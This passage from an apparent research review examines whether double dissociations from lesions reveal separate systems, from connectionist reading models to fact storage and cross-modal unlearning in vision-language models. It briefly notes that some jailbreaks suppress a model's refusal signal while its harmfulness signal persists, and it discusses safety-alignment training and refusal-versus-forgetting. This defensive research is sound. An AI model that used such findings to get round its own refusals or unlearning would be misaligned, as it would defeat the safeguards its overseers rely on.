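*HARC* (2026) later found the same separation in five families of models, but the two directions diverged only in certain layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they differed most in the late layers. A lesion in an early layer might therefore impair both abilities, and an experimenter who tested only that layer would see an association.

The separation is useful in practice because some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to flag dangerous requests. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for this task.

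None of these studies tested hazardous knowledge. Zhao and colleagues and *HARC* used harmful requests, but they measured whether the model recognized and refused them, not whether it could answer correctly. Only Jamaa and colleagues included models that take images. Han, AlKhamissi, Hanna, Cui and their colleagues used harmless tasks, and the separations they found are mostly between abilities that require different computations, such as grammar and arithmetic. A written question about a virus and a photograph of that virus call for the same fact, so even firm evidence that a model separates grammar from arithmetic gives little reason to expect it to store that fact separately for text and images.

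## The case that dissociations can arise without separate systems

Critics of double dissociation have often worked with systems they built or whose design they knew. They could damage a system, infer from a double dissociation that the two tasks depend on separate components, and check that inference against the design. In some of these systems, two tasks doubly dissociate even though both use every part. Others have separate components, but not the ones a researcher would infer from the effects of the damage.

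### Concrete and abstract words

People with deep dyslexia, the reading disorder that GR had, usually read concrete words much better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. The one known exception in the early 1990s was CAV, who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. CAV also did better with abstract words when matching spoken words to pictures, so the damage probably affected a system of meanings used for both speech and print. Researchers would usually infer from these two patients that the mind has separate systems for concrete and abstract meanings.

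Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, reproduced both patterns in a neural network without any such division. Units for a word's letters send signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 units for features of meaning, such as "living" or "found in woods", and further layers turn the meaning into a pronunciation. The meaning units also exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units, which shift a rough or incomplete meaning towards that of a word the network has learned. The network learned 20 pairs of words, each with a concrete word and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, had given the concrete words an average of 18.2 features and the abstract words 4.7, on the theory that people can say more about a rope than a role.

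They then removed connections at random, 50 times for each site and each amount of damage. Two of the results follow, given as average percentages of words read correctly.

| Lesion | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the connections from letters to intermediate units | 38.3 | 16.1 |
| 70% of the connections from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |

These scores pass the crossover test that Shallice set out five years earlier, so the two networks can't simply have lost different amounts of one resource.

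The dissociation arises because concrete words come to rely on the clean-up units more than abstract words do. A concrete word's many features together drive most clean-up units fully on or fully off, whereas an abstract word's few features leave many of these units near the middle of their range, where they contribute little. When damage to the letter connections distorts the signal, the clean-up units can often repair a concrete word but not an abstract one. When severe damage disables the clean-up units, concrete words lose that support, but the direct path from the letters is still enough for many abstract words.

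The reversal appears only after severe damage. With 20% of the connections to the clean-up units removed, the network read 78.9% of concrete words and 78.8% of abstract ones. The explanation also predicts that if abstract words rely more on the direct path, their meanings might be better organised than those of concrete words before clean-up begins, but Plaut and Shallice found the opposite. The activity of the clean-up units is better evidence for the explanation.

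Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used this network to argue against the standard inference. The network has no separate components for concrete and abstract words, because every word uses both pathways. Plaut also compared individual lesions of the same size and found that their effects varied enough to raise doubts about single-patient studies. A lesion at either site could produce either deficit, although each site usually produced the one in the table. A researcher who saw two unusual cases could therefore match each deficit to the wrong site.

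*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a related argument using a network with a single route and a single mechanism. Among many damaged copies of the network, some do unusually badly on one task and others on the other, depending on which connections they lose. These apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. This is a particular problem for a field that publishes its most striking patients, since they are most likely to come from the tails.

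A vision-language model might behave like Plaut's network. Suppose the model identifies a subject less certainly from a photograph than from a written name, and so relies more on later processing to answer questions with pictures. Damage to that later processing could then impair image questions more than text questions, and damage to the early layers could do the reverse, even if the model stored each fact only once.

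### A network with only two layers

Plaut's network has several sets of units, so a defender could argue that its two pathways amount to separate systems. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, removed most of that structure. Their network connects 51 letter units directly to 113 meaning units, which also connect to one another. It learned 80 words, 60 concrete and 20 abstract.

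They trained ten versions from different random starting points and stopped training when the networks handled both kinds of word equally well. They then made ten copies of each and damaged these 100 networks by removing between 10% and 80% of the connections of one type, in steps of 10%. They scored each network by the distance between the features it activated for a word and the correct features.

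After damage to the connections between letters and meanings, the copies usually did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. But at every level of damage, some copies showed the reverse, so damage to a single site could produce both patterns. After damage to the connections among the meaning units, the copies did worse on concrete words in all but a few borderline cases at low levels of damage, so even this very simple network had developed some division of labour. Malharin and colleagues suggest that concrete words share many features and that the connections among the meaning units help to keep them apart.

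The result at the first site is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers counted a copy as having a selective deficit if its error was larger for one kind of word, however small the difference. With 100 copies, chance alone would produce some deficits of each kind. The measure of error may also be biased against concrete words, which have more features. A network that activated no features would be at a distance of √*n* from a word with *n* features, which is 4 for a word with 16 features and 2 for a word with 4. This bias cannot explain why most lesions to the letter connections hurt abstract words more, but it may account for some of the exceptions and for part of the one-sided result at the other site.

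### Bullinaria and Chater's reply

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that double dissociations without separate systems come from networks that are too small. They trained networks on a mixture of regular and irregular items and damaged them in several ways. Once the networks were large enough, they found only single dissociations, in which regular items survived better than irregular ones. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria explains why and answers the apparent counterexamples.

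Training a network to pronounce "dint" also makes it better at "tint", because the same changes to its weights suit both words. Training it on "pint" makes it worse at "tint", since the vowel is different, and training it on "comb" has little effect on "tint". Changes for regular words therefore add up, while changes for irregular words partly cancel. Frequent words also get more training than rare ones, so the network learns regular and frequent words first and ends up with a larger margin against error on them.

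That margin determines what survives damage. The total input to an output unit *i* is

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>*a*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the activity of unit *j* in the layer below and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight of the connection between them. The output is correct if *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is far enough above or below zero. In a large network, removing connections at random shrinks all these totals towards zero, and the items with the smallest margins fail first. What the network learned last, it loses first. Since this order is the same whichever connections go, there is no second lesion that reverses it.

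The argument fails if a single connection contributes much of the total. Bullinaria measured the ratio of each connection's contribution to the total, *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>*a*<sub>*j*</sub>/*S*<sub>*i*</sub>, in networks with 30 and 100 hidden units, the units between input and output. Very few contributions were larger than the total with 100 hidden units, but many were with 30, because large positive and negative contributions cancelled each other out. Removing one of these can change an answer completely, so which items fail depends partly on chance. In effect, single units act as modules. To avoid this, a network may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

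This objection partly applies to both of the networks for concrete and abstract words. Plaut's had only 10 units in each hidden layer. In the network that Malharin and colleagues used, a four-letter word activates four letter units, so each meaning unit receives only four active connections from the spelling, and losing one could matter a lot. The copies that went against the trend may well be artefacts of small network size. But small size is a poor explanation for the averages in Plaut and Shallice's table, which come from 50 lesions each and fit a mechanism that should also work in a larger network.

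Another apparent counterexample came from Virginia Marchman, who in 1993 trained a network to form the past tense of verbs. When she damaged it, irregular verbs survived better than regular ones, contrary to what Bullinaria and Chater would predict. But the network had seen irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria showed that frequency can outweigh regularity and concluded that it explained Marchman's result. The same confusion could arise in a multimodal model. If its training data contain thousands of mentions of a virus by name but only a few labelled pictures of it, damage may cause the model to fail the picture questions first simply because it had less practice with them.

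Bullinaria accepts Plaut's findings but disputes the word "module". The two sets of connections contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so it's no surprise that damaging one set has the opposite effect to damaging the other. Whether they count as modules depends on the definition. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the traditional picture, in which the mind is a set of discrete components, each with its own function or type of representation. Plaut's pathways do not fit that description, but they would count as separate systems under a definition that requires only that two lesions disrupt different contributions. Bullinaria suggests that researchers might do better to describe their models and avoid the word "module".

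The reply also concedes that some systems keep different things in different places without having boundaries between their parts. In the visual cortex, for example, damage in one place causes blindness in one part of the visual field, and damage elsewhere causes blindness in another. This is a double dissociation, but the cortex is a continuous map with no natural line between the two places.

The other concession concerns fully distributed networks. Bullinaria trained a network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared in training. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, light damage mostly removed regular items and heavy damage mostly removed irregular ones. Removing hidden units from one copy and connections from another, in the right amounts, could produce a true crossover. A crossover can therefore occur without any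 part of the network being reserved for regular or irregular items. This is consistent with the proof about a single resource, because losing units and losing connections are different kinds of damage.

The example is less contrived than it looks. It needs a precise balance between frequency and regularity, but language tends towards such a balance by itself, because irregular words that people rarely use either become regular or disappear.

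A double dissociation does not show that each task has its own system, because Plaut's network produced one without separate systems. But distributed networks do not produce double dissociations in arbitrary directions either. Apart from chance effects in small networks, the examples so far all depend on a real difference in what the lesions damaged or in how the tasks use the network. Researchers can reasonably infer from a double dissociation that such a difference exists, but they need other evidence to identify it.

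### One setting that controls two tasks

Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, tried to remove even that difference. Their network draws either a loop or a spiral by repeatedly calculating

*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = λ*x*<sub>*n*</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>),

and plotting each value against the one before. If λ, which sets the strength of the feedback, is below 2, the result is a spiral, and if it is above 2, the result is a loop. They set λ to 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. They also spread the calculation over large groups of units, so that no single unit had much influence and every unit worked on both tasks.

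Damage that removes more excitatory than inhibitory connections weakens the feedback. If the feedback falls by 5%, the setting for loops becomes 2.05 × 0.95, or about 1.95, and the network draws a spiral instead. The network can still draw spirals when asked. Damage that strengthens the feedback by 5% does the opposite and turns spirals into loops. The result is a double dissociation and a crossover, but the two damaged networks differ only in the strength of one kind of feedback.

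The proof about single resources assumes that having more of the resource never makes either task worse. It doesn't apply to this example, because more feedback improves performance on loops but worsens it on spirals.

Ganis and Chater admit that one such system doesn't show that many brain systems work this way. It is also hard to imagine one setting that would turn one way of reading into another, although they reply that the case of loops and spirals is obvious only in hindsight. They suggest testing whether people can do both tasks at once. A network like theirs can't, so if people can, they probably aren't using a system of this kind.

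### Reversed association

In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern, which they called a reversed association. It also covers cases where a change helps one task and harms the other. Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* (2003) explains it in terms of two comparisons, one in which the scores on both tasks move in the same direction and one in which they move in opposite directions. The following invented scores for a vision-language model show how it could arise.

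| Model | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 90% | 90% |
| After lesion 1 | 30% | 70% |
| After lesion 2 | 70% | 30% |

The undamaged model scores higher than either damaged model on both kinds of question, but of the two damaged models, the one that scores higher on one kind scores lower on the other.

A single process can't produce a reversed association if its effect on each task is monotonic, meaning that it only raises the score or only lowers it. If the process affects both tasks in the same direction, the scores can never move in opposite directions, for the same reason that a single resource can't produce a crossover. If it raises one score and lowers the other, as with loops and spirals, the scores can never move together. A reversed association includes both kinds of movement, so there must be more than one process, a non-monotonic effect on at least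 one task, or both.

This stricter test often adds little work to a lesion experiment on a model. If two damaged copies show a crossover and each does worse than the undamaged model on both tasks, the results from all three already show a reversed association. The network that draws loops and spirals would fail the test if the researcher records only whether it draws the right shape, because neither kind of damage harms both tasks.

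But monotonic effects are a substantial assumption. Suppose the researcher instead scores how closely each drawing matches the original. Any change in feedback, up or down, makes both drawings at least slightly worse, and a change that turns one shape into the other makes that drawing much worse. The undamaged network does best on both tasks, and the two damaged networks show a crossover. Changing this single setting produces a reversed association because performance on each task peaks at one value and falls on either side of it. Before relying on the test, an experimenter would need to argue that the lesion doesn't change a setting that works this way.

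Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association shows that the two processes are functionally independent, so that neither one determines the other. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. Suppose that the first task depends on the sum of two processes, *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>, and that the first process completely determines the second by the rule *p*<sub>2</sub> = −*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>. The score on the first task is then

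*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>,

which rises until *p*<sub>1</sub> reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on the second task simply rises with *p*<sub>1</sub>, the two scores move together at first and then in opposite directions. That is a reversed association, even though one process controls the other and each separate effect is monotonic.

They also listed which arrangements of one or two processes remain possible under various assumptions. A researcher can rule out every arrangement in which one process controls the other only by assuming that all the effects go in the same direction, so that improving one process never harms the other process or either task. Under that assumption, an ordinary crossover is enough to reject a single process. Reversed association is most useful when nobody knows which way the effects go, but it then shows only that there is more than one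 process, not how the processes are related.

### Real components and wrong conclusions

A system can also have clearly separate parts that a double dissociation misidentifies. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) give the example of a flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores a single bit, built from two AND gates, two OR gates and three NOT gates. In one mode, it repeats each item in a stream of *a*s and *b*s as it arrives, and in the other, which they call rehearsal, it holds one item and ignores whatever follows.

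They cut wires and altered gates one at a time. Five lesions abolished repetition alone, nine abolished rehearsal alone, and sixteen abolished both. Both tasks rely on the circuit's AND gates, which control whether new input gets in, and its OR gates, which form a loop that holds the last value. Repetition needs both because each new item has to pass through the loop on its way out, and rehearsal does because an item has to get in before the loop can hold it. A neuropsychologist who saw only the lesion results might wrongly propose one module for repetition, another for rehearsal, and a decision system that chooses between them.

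The circuit's design helps explain the failures. In all five cases of lost repetition, the circuit locked on to *b* after the first *b* it received. A memory that can store a *b* but can't clear it would do that, and it could still hold a *b* during rehearsal. The fault is in changing the contents of a memory that both tasks use, even though it looks like the loss of a repetition module.

Chater and Ganis argue that inferring separate systems from a double dissociation wrongly assumes that damage only reduces a component's resource. A damaged AND gate can become any of the 16 possible two-input gates, including one that is always on and one that is always off. Two faults that preserve the same proportion of the gate's correct responses can therefore have quite different effects on the tasks that rely on it.

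Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) gives an example from athletics. Throwing the javelin and putting the shot use nearly all the same parts of the motor system, including the same hand, but they put pressure on slightly different areas of skin. An athlete with blisters from too much javelin practice can still put the shot but can't throw the javelin, and one with blisters from putting the shot has the opposite problem. If bodies were invisible and we could see only the javelins and shots in flight, we might wrongly conclude that the two events use different parts of the motor system.

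A supporter can reply that the two patches of skin really are different, and that the inference only requires each task to depend on something that the other depends on less or not at all. That is true, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting. Someone who wants to know how people throw things learns very little from the location of a blister. The equivalent in a vision-language model would be two lesions that affect small differences in how it handles text and image questions, while the knowledge itself is in a part that both kinds of question use.

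Chater also describes a double dissociation that comes entirely from back-up strategies. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write well with it. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The two tasks normally use the same parts of the body and differ only in which part has a substitute.

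*Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) reports a similar result in a small network that classified logic problems. The researchers removed hidden units one at a time and compared the resulting errors with what each unit had responded to before its removal. Removing one unit made the network fail on "if … then" problems, and removing another made it fail on "not both … and" problems. The second unit specialised in "not both … and" problems, but the first had responded to both kinds, even though removing it caused no errors on the "not both … and" ones. A unit can therefore take part in a task without being necessary for it, presumably because other units can compensate for its loss.

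These networks had only 9 or 16 hidden units, so Bullinaria would expect single units to matter more than they would in a large model. Medler and colleagues also found some support for the other side, since removing units with a clear specialisation tended to cause specific errors, while removing units with no clear role caused few or none. They conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialisation inside a network, but that errors alone can give the wrong idea of what the specialised parts do.

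### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

The most elaborate test of this kind used a chip that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an early Atari games console down to its 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up its circuits. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the console could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

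Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, the two lesions form a perfect double dissociation. The experiment has no random noise, and each lesion removes exactly one part and leaves the others as they were, so subtractivity holds better than it could in a patient.

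Jonas and Kording nevertheless call the finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, which add binary digits for any program that needs them. A game fails without a particular transistor if its instructions use the circuit in a way that depends on that transistor. Another game may use the same circuit differently or not at all. The dissociation therefore depends partly on how programmers wrote the games, and there is no reason to expect a "Donkey Kong transistor" to be irrelevant to a fourth game.

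Starting a game also involves thousands of different operations. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic. A transistor needed only for that operation would be a good candidate for part of the circuit that performs it. Similarly, to answer a question about a picture of a virus, a model has to recognise the virus, understand the question, recall the fact and produce an answer. If a lesion makes only the picture questions fail, an experimenter has to test those steps separately to find out which one it damaged.

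Jonas and Kording set a high standard because they wanted to know how the chip computes, while a developer may only want to know which part to remove. Even for that purpose, a lesion that looks selective may be selective only among the tasks someone tested. A developer who removed the supposed Donkey Kong transistor would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running, but might find out only later which other programs needed it.

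## The case for treating a dissociation as evidence between rival explanations

Davies accepts that a double dissociation can occur without a separate system for each task, as engineered circuits and simulated networks have shown, but still defends the method. These counterexamples would refute a special rule of logic for inferring separate modules from a double dissociation, but Davies could find hardly any neuropsychologist who clearly relies on such a rule. No other science has one either. A theory that explains some evidence must go beyond it, so the evidence can't logically guarantee the theory. Critics have written papers with titles like "Why double dissociations don't mean much", but Davies remarks that nobody writes such papers about reaction times, which don't prove anything either.

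Davies's alternative is inference to the best explanation, in which researchers list the plausible explanations and choose the best one. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, notes that logic alone can settle a question, for example when an experiment contradicts a hypothesis, but that this is rare. Davies also borrows Lipton's distinction between the "likeliest" explanation, which is the most probable given the evidence, and the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding if it were true.

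### A longer list of explanations

Early theories in neuropsychology were diagrams of boxes and arrows. Researchers had only one serious explanation for a double dissociation, which was that each task had its own box, because a diagram in which the tasks shared every box offered no obvious way to explain it. Networks such as Plaut's, which produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, added other explanations. Davies concedes that a double dissociation can no longer settle which theory is right by itself, and that researchers have to compare the theories using everything else they know.

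Research on reading aloud shows how this works. People with surface dyslexia can read "mint" and the made-up word "slint", but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". People with phonological dyslexia can read "mint" and "pint" but not "slint". Coltheart's dual-route model explains this with one route that looks up whole words and another that turns letters into sounds. The rival "triangle" model has a direct route that can learn every kind of word, and a second route through meaning that helps with irregular words. Each model can explain both disorders, so researchers turned to other evidence.

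Surface dyslexia often accompanies a loss of word meanings. The triangle model can explain this because, in that model, meanings help people read irregular words. Coltheart attributes it to where the two systems lie in the brain. The triangle model's explanation may be more satisfying, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. Coltheart also points to patients who have lost word meanings but still read irregular words normally. Defenders of the triangle model reply that patients differed in how much they relied on meaning before their injury. Coltheart calls that reply circular, since nobody measured this reliance beforehand.

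For likeliness, Davies turns to Bayes' rule. If *D* is the double dissociation, *T*<sub>1</sub> a theory with a single route and *T*<sub>2</sub> a theory with two, then

*P*(*T*<sub>2</sub> | *D*) / *P*(*T*<sub>1</sub> | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | *T*<sub>2</sub>) / *P*(*D* | *T*<sub>1</sub>)] × [*P*(*T*<sub>2</sub>) / *P*(*T*<sub>1</sub>)].

The last ratio compares how probable the theories were beforehand. The ratio before it, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the double dissociation is under each theory. If the likelihood ratio is above 1, the evidence favours two routes, although a single-route theory will still be more probable overall if its initial advantage was large enough.

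Davies takes a value for *P*(*D* | *T*<sub>1</sub>) from an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow. They trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. Of these, 126 copies still handled regular verbs but not irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. Two copies picked at random would therefore form a double dissociation with probability 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. Nobody has the matching figure for a two-route network. Davies suggests getting it by damaging a network with one route trained on regular verbs and another on irregular ones.

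The figure of 1.3 in a million is a poor guide to published cases, because neuropsychologists don't pick patients at random. Anyone who searched all 13,720 copies would find a double dissociation. The relevant probability is the chance of finding such a pair in the whole search, which may be high under both theories. The counts of each kind of loss may be more informative. Plunkett and Bandelow expect a two-route network to produce a more even balance than 126 to 1.

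### Knowing where the lesions are

Coltheart has argued that findings about the brain can't help us choose between theories of the mind, because a theory that posits two modules doesn't predict where they are. Davies replies that such a theory doesn't predict the effects of brain damage either, so the same argument would make double dissociations worthless as evidence. Both kinds of evidence count only if we assume something about how modules are laid out in the brain.

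He illustrates this with an imaginary brain with just two places. A single route would be spread over both. If there are two routes, it is equally likely that each is spread over both places or that each occupies its own place. The table gives his invented probabilities that two patients will show a double dissociation.

| Patients' lesions | Single route | Two routes, spread out | Two routes, one in each place |
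|---|---|---|---|
| In different places | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| In the same place | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

If we don't know where the lesions are, the average for two routes is 0.0255, which is 25.5 times the figure for a single route. If we know they are in different places, only the first row applies, so the average rises to 0.0505 and the ratio to 50.5. Teuber's requirement that the lesions be in different places therefore strengthens the inference.

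The gain depends on the two routes being in the same places in both patients. If they were as likely to be swapped as not, the ratio would fall back to 25.5. Two copies of one AI model avoid this problem because they start with identical weights. But the experimenter still has to know where the damage is, which is hard to determine after unlearning.

### Whether deficits can single out one architecture

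In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) asks whether any method could infer the true architecture from patients' deficits, whatever that architecture is. He treats an architecture as a diagram of inputs, modules and outputs, and damage as the deletion of some of its parts. He assumes that every pattern of loss the diagram allows will eventually appear in some patient. A method succeeds if it reaches the right diagram and does not change afterwards, even if the researcher never knows that this has happened.

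Suppose people can see or hear a word and respond by saying or writing it, which makes four abilities. If all four depend on one central module, damage to an input or an output removes at least two of them, and damage to the module removes them all. A patient who has lost only the ability to repeat heard words aloud would rule this design out. Glymour describes six designs for four such abilities and shows that a method can tell them apart by picking the design that allows every pattern of loss seen so far and as few others as possible. But a seventh design, which adds a redundant module to one of the six, allows exactly the same patterns of loss as the original, so no number of patients could distinguish the two.

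The problem gets much worse if partial damage to a module can remove only the ability that demands most of it. Damage to the central module could then impair the repetition of heard words and nothing else, so the patient's case would no longer rule out that module. Glymour calls the task "hopeless" unless researchers already know which abilities demand most of each module. He concluded that neuropsychology needed better arguments about how demanding its tasks are, not that it was futile.

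Davies answers that evidence from patients only has to shift support from one theory to another, and need not guarantee that we discover the true architecture. This is a lower standard, but it also takes into account how common each loss is, whereas Glymour considers only which losses are possible. If the central-module design predicts the loss of a single ability only after a specific amount of damage, then finding many patients with that loss is evidence against the design. Davies's approach fails to distinguish two designs only when each pattern of losses is equally probable under both, because the likelihood ratio is then always 1.

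Access to every weight in an artificial network doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing between rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They found 85 subnetworks that could do this perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 possible interpretations each. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. These networks are tiny, and those trained on several tasks had fewer explanations, so a large model may be less ambiguous.

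Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar ambiguity in three language models with between 1 and 2 billion weights. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 cases this made the model prefer the first step's answer, such as Simba. Yavuz then tested every subset of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to cause the change. An experimenter who found only one of these subsets might mistake it for the only set of neurons that matters.

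*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends an approach much like Davies's, in which researchers test a finding against explicit rivals and keep probability spread among the explanations they can't separate until a more discriminating test is available. Cui and colleagues propose such a test for their own work. General damage could explain the effect of their lesion to shared weights, so they suggest comparing lesions that do equal general damage but remove different weights.

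### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that after a lesion, a vision-language model fails written questions about a virus but still answers questions that show a picture of it. Four rival explanations each have a prior probability of 0.25. The posterior, an explanation's probability after seeing the result, is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products across all four explanations.

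| Explanation | Likelihood of the result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Amodal store, store damaged | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Amodal store, text route damaged | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Modality-specific stores, text store damaged | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Redundant storage | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The first explanation gets a low likelihood because damage to a shared store should also affect the picture questions. Redundant storage also gets a low likelihood because a spare copy should keep the written answers working, unless the lesion hit a text route that all the copies share. The result counts heavily against both of these explanations, but it doesn't favor either of the two middle explanations over the other, because its likelihood is 0.80 under each, a ratio of 1.

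We could break the tie by giving the simpler explanation a higher prior, but a second test would be more convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes simplicity among the features that make an explanation of a network more likely to be true, and a single store is arguably simpler than two. But training might not produce the arrangement that is easiest for people to describe.

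Suppose the experimenter briefly retrains the model, and the written answers return faster than the model could learn new facts. Such a fast recovery is more probable if the knowledge is still there and the model has only lost access to it. The posteriors from the first test serve as the priors for this one.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of fast relearning | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodal store, store damaged | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
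| Amodal store, text route damaged | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Modality-specific stores, text store damaged | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Redundant storage | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The damaged route is now 3.5 times as probable as the damaged text store. If relearning had been slow, the likelihoods would have been 0.30 for the damaged route and 0.80 for the damaged text store, and the text store would have been more probable, at 0.68 to 0.26. Either result is informative because the two explanations predict different relearning speeds. Asking more written questions of the same kind would not help, since both explanations predict that the model will fail those too.

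### Where the numbers and the rivals come from

The calculation is only as accurate as its likelihoods. If this kind of lesion were half as likely to destroy a text store, the first test alone would have favoured the damaged route by 0.62 to 0.31. The likelihoods depend on how the experimenter makes the lesion. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so the first result was no evidence that they held facts about a particular city. Researchers could estimate likelihoods by lesioning models whose storage they already know, much as Davies proposes for verbs, but the estimates would apply only if those models resemble the one being studied.

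A more serious weakness is that the list of rivals may be incomplete. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, set out the "argument of the bad lot": we can choose only among the explanations we have thought of, and the best of these may still be false. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, replies that this refutes only poorly formulated versions of abductive inference. Davies's version is fairly modest, since he warns that evidence for a theory over one competitor may not favour it over the others. But this limit is easy to miss when the posteriors of the listed rivals add up to 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that restricting the candidates to a short list is itself an assumption.

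The worked example leaves out the possibility that the model has learned to decline written questions about the virus, which experimenters have good reason to consider. Suppose this explanation has the same prior probability as each of the others, and likelihoods of 0.80 for the first result and 0.70 for fast relearning. The probability of a damaged text route then drops from 0.73 to 0.42, the same as for the new explanation, although the evidence hasn't changed. An experimenter could set aside some probability for explanations nobody has thought of, but would have no principled way to update it, because nobody knows how probable an unknown explanation would make the result.

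## Whether forgetting that crosses modalities shows a shared store

The most direct way to find out whether a vision-language model stores a fact once or separately for each modality is to make it forget the fact in one modality and test it in the other. If text and image questions draw on one amodal store, destroying that store should make the model fail both. Several groups have run this experiment, and they disagree about how much forgetting transfers between modalities and in which direction it transfers more easily.

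Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, gave the first evidence that training on text might be enough. They reasoned that these models convert every picture into a form the language model can read, so a change to the language model should affect answers to both kinds of question. They trained only the language model inside two versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on written requests. Training minimized

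*L* = −0.5*L*<sub>harm</sub> + *L*<sub>refuse</sub> + *L*<sub>keep</sub>.

*L*<sub>harm</sub> is the loss on harmful responses, so the minus sign makes those responses less probable. *L*<sub>refuse</sub> falls as the model becomes more likely to reply that it can't assist, and *L*<sub>keep</sub> rises if the model's answers to harmless requests move away from the original model's. On one set of requests with pictures, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that an automated safety classifier labeled harmful fell from 75.7% before training to 7.5% afterwards. On a second set, it fell from 37.5% to 1.8%.

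These figures don't show whether the model lost any knowledge. The second term of the objective trains it to refuse, and a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in general may refuse them in either modality, wherever the facts are stored. *CUSE* (2026), a later paper on multimodal unlearning, cites the same work as evidence that text unlearning affects answers about pictures but doesn't guarantee consistent forgetting.

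### Paired questions about the same facts

For their paired questions, Liu and colleagues kept a subject only if models from two families could recognize it both from its name and from a picture. They trained with one picture of each subject and tested with another, so a model couldn't do well at forgetting just by learning to fail on a particular photograph. The passages used in image training say "the person in the picture" instead of the name.

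The study compared four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent makes true passages about the subject less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also pushes the model away from true passages, by treating them as examples of bad answers. A third method trains the model to prefer false passages to true ones, and the fourth trains it to reply that it doesn't know. The results below are for NPO on Qwen3-VL-8B, with all weights trainable.

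| Training | Text accuracy | Relative fall | Image accuracy | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | | 82.6% | |
| On text | 49.8% | 41.5% | 71.0% | 14.0% |
| On images with text | 62.9% | 26.1% | 45.2% | 45.3% |

The relative fall is the share of its original accuracy that the model lost. After text training, accuracy on text questions fell from 85.1% to 49.8%, a relative fall of 41.5%. The relative fall on image questions was only 14.0%, about a third as much. Image training carried over more, with a relative fall of 45.3% on image questions and 26.1% on text questions, more than half as much.

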